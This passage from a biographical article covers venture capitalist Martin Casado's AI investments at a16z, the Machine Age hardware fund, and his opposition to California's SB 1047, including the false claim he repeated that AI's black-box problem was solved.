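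Within weeks of the essay's publication, SiliconANGLE's *Cloud costs ignite fresh debate in tech community* (2021) reported that the essay had restarted an argument about where companies should run their software. Wang and Casado had predicted that the big cloud providers would have to accept lower profit margins or lose customers' workloads. In *The Cloud Killed Infrastructure, Long Live Infrastructure!*, Casado (2022) expected those workloads to go to specialized clouds.

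Companies don't seem to have left the cloud in large numbers. In the talk that Dong reports, a16z's partners estimated the largest cloud companies' capital spending at about $700 billion for 2026 and expected over $1 trillion in 2027. Much of this is for AI, which the 2021 essay did not cover, so an individual software company could still be paying too much for cloud services.

### Cursor, OpenRouter and the other AI investments

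The infrastructure team has invested in OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and the coding tool Cursor, according to Loconsolo (2026), in *A16z just raised $1.7B for AI infrastructure. Here's where it's going*. The team also backed Ideogram and Black Forest Labs, which make image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Jennifer Li, another general partner, oversees the investments in Ideogram and ElevenLabs. Casado or his team also invested in World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space and was co-founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and in Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

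Two of these bets paid off within four days of each other in August 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought Cursor, which was worth $400 million when a16z first invested in 2024 and $29.3 billion by November 2025. Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, calls the acquisition the biggest sale of a startup to another company ever. a16z had also invested in SpaceX before the deal.

Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, whose software picks a model for each task and tracks the cost. OpenRouter (2026) reported traffic of more than 10 trillion tokens a day. Stripe did not disclose the price. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites reports of $7.5 billion in the New York Times and more than $8 billion in Axios. Months before the deal, investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7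 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Stripe announced on November 10, 2026 that the sale had closed.

The two deals together were worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. Dotan puts the return on OpenRouter at more than 50 times the investment in two years. At a price of $7.5 billion, that would mean a16z invested at a valuation of at most about $150 million.

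Casado contacted Dotan after the sales to talk about the business, and he was most animated about how investors were trying to claim credit. He called it "a historical relic" for individual partners to claim deals. He said he had done almost 200 deals and could not think of one he had found, judged and closed without essential help from other people. This view suits a firm that raises money for teams, but it also fits what is known about Cursor, whose story Casado, Wang and Bornstein told together on an a16z podcast. Investments described as Casado's are therefore often the team's.

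### The Machine Age Fund

At the end of August 2026 the firm announced a $1.1 billion fund for the hardware that AI runs on. a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*, which Casado wrote with Horowitz and three others, lists chips, memory, networking and storage, as well as complete systems such as data centers, robots and AI appliances for the home. The firm had already backed several such companies. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* that one of them, Heron Power, makes data center transformers that use power chips instead of a metal coil in liquid.

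This was a change for Casado, who had refused to sell hardware at Nicira. The case for the fund is that supply can't keep up with demand. Hardware makers are used to growing by at most 20 to 30 percent a year, but according to the post, they would have to grow by 100 percent or more to catch up. Server racks once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each and now draw 100 to 250, and the partners expect 1,000 within three years.

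According to Dong, Casado also argued that a company could justify designing a custom chip for a single model, which he said had never been possible before. If a frontier model costs up to $5 billion to train, its developer has to earn about twice that, or $10 billion, from running it to recover the cost. A chip that made running the model 20 percent more efficient would save $2 billion, enough to pay for designing the chip.

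He also rejected the comparison with the telecom bubble around 2000, when companies laid optical fiber that nobody used. He said that today's AI chips are sold before they are made, and that buyers have booked key parts until 2028. These advance orders are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence against a bubble, because they depend on what buyers expect to earn from AI, and those expectations could be wrong.

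### Financial interest in AI

Casado and a16z make money when AI companies become more valuable. The $8 billion from Cursor and OpenRouter shows how much can depend on a few AI companies, but not how much Casado himself earned, because a venture fund invests mostly other people's money and its partners normally keep a share of the profits.

Rules that make AI models more expensive to build, delay their release or limit who may use them could reduce the value of a16z's investments. The firm is open about this. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) described bad government policies as the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech". They published it in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047.

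The firm's interests are wider than the name "Little Tech" suggests, because it has also invested in OpenAI, one of the largest developers. A safety rule that applied only to the largest models could cost OpenAI money and help a smaller rival that a16z also partly owns. The Machine Age Fund depends on companies continuing to build data centers. Although the same rule could affect these investments differently, most would suffer if regulation slowed the whole industry.

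Casado has sometimes published views unfavorable to the market he invests in. In the 2020 essay, he warned about the margins of AI startups while a16z was investing in them. This is imperfect evidence of his independence, because an investor who is still buying can benefit when others think less of the startups.

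## How Casado came to speak on AI policy, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 a16z published an open letter to President Biden about AI regulation. Advocates of safety rules often describe AI models as "black boxes", because nobody can follow the reasoning behind their answers. The signers told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". That claim was false, and Casado repeated it to the US Senate a month later.

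### The "black box" claim

The signers included Andreessen, Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. The If Anyone Builds It page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* says a16z also made the claim to the UK Parliament. The page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of more powerful AI, so it is not a neutral source on a16z.

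In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a December 6 Senate forum on AI risk, Casado wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem".

The claim supported his main argument, that open source makes software safer. Anyone can read open-source code, so thousands of people can search it for flaws. Outsiders can run, test and change an open AI model, but what they download is mostly billions of numbers whose meaning nobody fully understands. If researchers had solved the black-box problem, people could inspect a model much as they inspect code.

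His other arguments in the statement did not depend on the claim. He told the Senate that strict rules would let a few large companies control AI, shut out academics who could not afford to build their own models, and put the American lead over China at risk.

Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, described the field six months after the letter. Anthropic had just identified millions of "features", groups of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts, inside one of its models. This was a breakthrough, but finding all the features with the same method would have taken more computing power than training the model.

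Carmack later called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it was not true. The journalist Garrison Lovely publicized both admissions in June 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by a16z or the signers to correct the record with either government. The problem is still unsolved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that tools for translating its internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

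### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that were fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of more than $10 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, report to the state and be able to shut the model down. Catastrophic harm meant mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer that had not taken reasonable care could have been liable for such harm.

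Andreessen and Horowitz had made opposition to such rules part of their "Little Tech" platform, and several people at the firm campaigned against the bill. Casado became the best known of them. He argued against it on social media and in interviews, and urged founders to speak up. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) calls him "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed it.

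Casado gave the fullest account of his reasons in an August 2024 podcast interview with Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Krishnan was then a colleague at a16z and later became a White House adviser on AI. He introduced the interview by saying that he disliked the bill too, but he put the case for it to Casado at some length.

Krishnan, who knew Casado as calm, asked why he was so worked up. Casado described himself as a moderate Democrat who avoided politics. He had last spoken out some 25 years earlier, during the disputes over cryptography, the internet and digital copyright, when he thought bad laws would stifle software. He believed those disputes had produced good policy and that people had since forgotten the lessons. "I really love computer science," he said. He also had some background in the subject from his security work at Livermore and from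 a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy that he had helped create and teach with William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense.

Casado insisted that Andreessen and Horowitz had not asked him to campaign. That is believable, since he plainly cared about the issue, but as an investor at their firm he could share its interests without being told to.

The bill passed both houses, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message partly matched Casado's argument. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

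Casado said afterwards that he had been "actually driving the conversation". His effect on the result is hard to measure because the other opponents included OpenAI, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Democrats in Congress, such as Nancy Pelosi.

### The argument from marginal risk

Casado starts from the fact that AI is software, and software already has rules. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2024, he complained that lawmakers were trying to "conjure net-new regulations without drawing from those lessons". He gave examples in his December 2024 Fortune article, *a16z partner Martin Casado*. He thought task forces against online child abuse and the extension of lawful wiretapping to computer systems had worked, while attempts to "regulate math" or put backdoors in phones and encryption had failed every time.

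Casado's account of this history isn't entirely consistent. He told Krishnan that the late-1990s limits on computing power were "laughably bad", but wrote in Fortune that export restrictions on chips had probably helped the United States.

The existing rules also have a gap, which Casado has come close to admitting. He called SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills because it made developers liable, which he said departed from 30 to 40 years of policy, though he allowed that "maybe it's something worth doing with AI". If decades of policy have not held developers responsible for catastrophic misuse of their products, the current rules do not cover the risk that worried Wiener.

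Casado would accept new rules if somebody showed a marginal risk, meaning one that AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Krishnan's test was to show something a model can do that a college student can't do with Google. Casado thinks the early internet did pose new risks of this kind. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself, disabled computers. The internet also changed national security, because the countries that relied on it most were the most exposed to attack.

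He saw nothing comparable in AI. In an October 2024 WSJ podcast, *U.S. AI Policy Is in a 'Dangerous Place' Says VC Martin Casado*, he said that concrete risks had not materialized. In his Fortune article, he wrote that many people had considered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He also wrote that deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings, had not swung the 2024 election as people had feared. He concluded that AI appeared to be "tremendously safe".

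These examples are good evidence that people have exaggerated some dangers, but much weaker evidence about models that did not exist yet, which were the bill's main concern. The Morris worm is also an awkward precedent, because the evidence of the danger was the damage itself. The internet recovered from it, but a society might not recover as easily from an engineered disease. Krishnan put the other side's case to Casado, which is that precautions may be worth taking even if there is only a 1 or 2 percent chance of building something smarter than people.

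Casado answered that he would fund a lot of research into marginal risk, so that policy could follow evidence without waiting for a disaster. He also expected progress in AI to level off. He argued that computer systems follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Processor speed, memory and network speed had all looked as if they would grow forever, but he said such curves flatten "100% of the time". He thought that economists and other outsiders who assumed the curve would keep rising did not understand how systems behave, and that progress in AI models already seemed to be slowing.

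This is an engineer's argument, and a reasonable one, but it leaves out how much a technology can improve before it levels off. Processors became millions of times faster before they did, and a technology can become dangerous well before it stops improving.

He was also quick to dismiss experts who disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, supported the bill. Casado described them as "two Canadian academics" who had no experience of technology policy and would not have to live with the results. That could be a reason to discount their advice on California law, but it doesn't affect whether they are right about the risk.

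### Large models, startups and open source

Casado said that if the research came too slowly, he would regulate particular uses of AI. He suggested rules on deepfakes, a complete ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, and protection for personal data that a model might reveal. None of these problems depends on how much a model costs to train.

He thought the bill's focus on large models was a mistake, because a small model trained on classified information for $1 million could be very dangerous, while a $100 million model could be harmless. Supporters of regulation often worried that a chatbot could design a new nerve agent or toxin. Casado replied that large general models "do basically averaging" and so could not invent one. He recalled an early report that an AI had designed a "novel" toxin. His a16z colleague Vijay Pande, who has taught at Stanford, had looked at the parts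 and found that they were all toxic already. Casado worried more about a small model built for biology, similar to the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

Casado was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, and Newsom agreed. The best defense of the threshold is that the most expensive general models are usually the most capable, so new abilities are likely to appear in them first. The danger from small biological models is a reason to write another rule for them, but it doesn't show that the largest models are safe.

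Casado objected to the bill on behalf of startups. Krishnan asked him why a founder should care about a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Casado admitted to a bias but said he worked with several private companies that would soon train models at that cost. He gave the example of a startup that raises $130 million and spends 80 percent of it on AI chips. That comes to $104 million, which would exceed the threshold if all the spending counted toward one model. He also complained that nobody knew whether to count a single training run or several years of them.

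The final text was clearer than Casado suggested, because it counted only the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices when training began. Most startups would have been far below the limit. Those above it could have afforded to write a safety plan, although the lawsuits he feared would have cost more.

His argument about open source was stronger because it held even if startups never crossed the line themselves. Many of them build on models that Meta and other large companies give away. If Meta could be held liable for what strangers did with its models, it might stop releasing them, which would hurt everyone who depended on them. Casado said that Meta had already withheld models from the European Union because of unclear laws there.

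He had a similar worry that courts enforcing the duty to take reasonable precautions might judge every developer against the one that spent the most on safety, which he took to be Anthropic. He compared this with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which he believed had protected the large social networks from smaller competitors.

Wiener's supporters could answer that a company should think hard before releasing a model that anyone can modify, because the company cannot recall it. A higher cost threshold would not have resolved this conflict between safety and access.

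### Charges of misleading the public

Lovely accused a16z's campaign of misleading people. The black-box claim is the clearest support for this, though it came before the bill. The warnings about prison are harder to judge. Business opponents wrote to Wiener that the bill's criminal penalties would deter innovation. Early versions did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime, and the danger to honest developers was small. Legislators removed the provision in August 2024.

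Casado made some doubtful claims of his own. He told Krishnan that every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill, but founders who talk to a leading investor, and often want his money, are not a representative sample. He also cited Li as an independent expert. She may well have reached her view on her own, but his team at a16z had invested in her company, World Labs, so her support was less independent of the firm than it sounded.

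In December 2024, after the veto, Casado acknowledged his financial interest at a Fortune conference. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, as Brice reports. He thought he should be "a voice" in the debate but not lead it, and he hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers from then on.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke at the same event. Casado had often cited her as someone who took AI safety seriously but still thought it was too early for new laws. She shared his frustration, counting 120 federal proposals on AI in the past year and 600 more in 45 states, and called the situation "a madness". But Song also co-wrote a proposal, which Li signed, for better research on risks, closer monitoring of AI after release and greater transparency about how companies design and develop it. Such transparency puts a duty on developers,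 so Song was less opposed to the aims of SB 1047 than Casado suggested by citing her.

Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, writes that Casado's firm, a16z, was spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy. It had helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political group that can raise unlimited donations, and had successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston works for the Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry. The money was the firm's, not Casado's, but the spending makes his hope that academics would lead the debate look unrealistic.

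### Open models, federal policy and the limits of prediction

By 2025 the federal government had become more sympathetic to Casado's views. In *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), an August podcast, he and his a16z colleagues Anjney Midha and Erik Torenberg discussed how Washington had moved from talking about pausing AI to trying to win an AI race. They contrasted executive orders that they thought had discouraged innovation with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which promoted open source. They also credited China's rapid progress with changing the debate.

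China had been part of his case since the Senate statement, but his emphasis changed. In 2023 he warned that regulation could cost the United States its lead. In a later interview, which The a16z Show replayed in December 2025, he worried that Chinese companies were coming to dominate open-source models. If the best free models are Chinese, an American law that discourages open releases could leave startups depending on Chinese models, and would do little to keep powerful models away from people who want to misuse them.

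On an a16z podcast of August 26, 2026, with Torenberg and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, Casado said he had made a more basic mistake. He had not foreseen that companies could keep putting in so much money and that the models would keep getting better. He still believed that AI would not improve itself in a sudden, rapid takeoff. But if somebody put $20 billion into a model, he said, he and Sinofsky could test it however they liked and still not understand what it could do. He had decided to stop predicting the limits of such systems. Long (龙) published a report and transcript of the podcast in Chinese in *知名风投a16z*.

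This undermines much of his 2024 argument against precaution, which relied on progress leveling off. It also strengthens the case for testing. If even an experienced computer scientist can't predict what a $20 billion model will do, its developer has good reason to look for dangerous abilities before releasing it, as SB 1047 would have required. Casado did not draw that conclusion in the podcast.

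Casado also said that a team of 20 people could now make good use of $1 billion, which no small startup could have done ten years earlier. That supports his claim that the bill's $100 million threshold is not a high bar for a startup. But it also means that a very small company could build a very powerful model, so its small size would be a poor reason to exempt it.

He was still unimpressed by AI's success in mathematics. He compared the models to the best StarCraft player in history, extremely good at a game with no obvious link to the economy. He reasoned that the market had never valued the answers highly, because the combined salaries of all the researchers who had worked on these problems were not very large. Torenberg had mentioned an engineer who asked Anthropic's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Three months later Levent Alpöge,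 a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof doesn't settle Casado's question about economic value, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2024 claim that large models only average what they have seen.

Computer security, the field Casado started in, now offers a better test of marginal risk than any he had in 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The jump in exploitation is the kind of evidence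 Casado had asked for, though it came from a large general model and he had worried more about small specialized ones.
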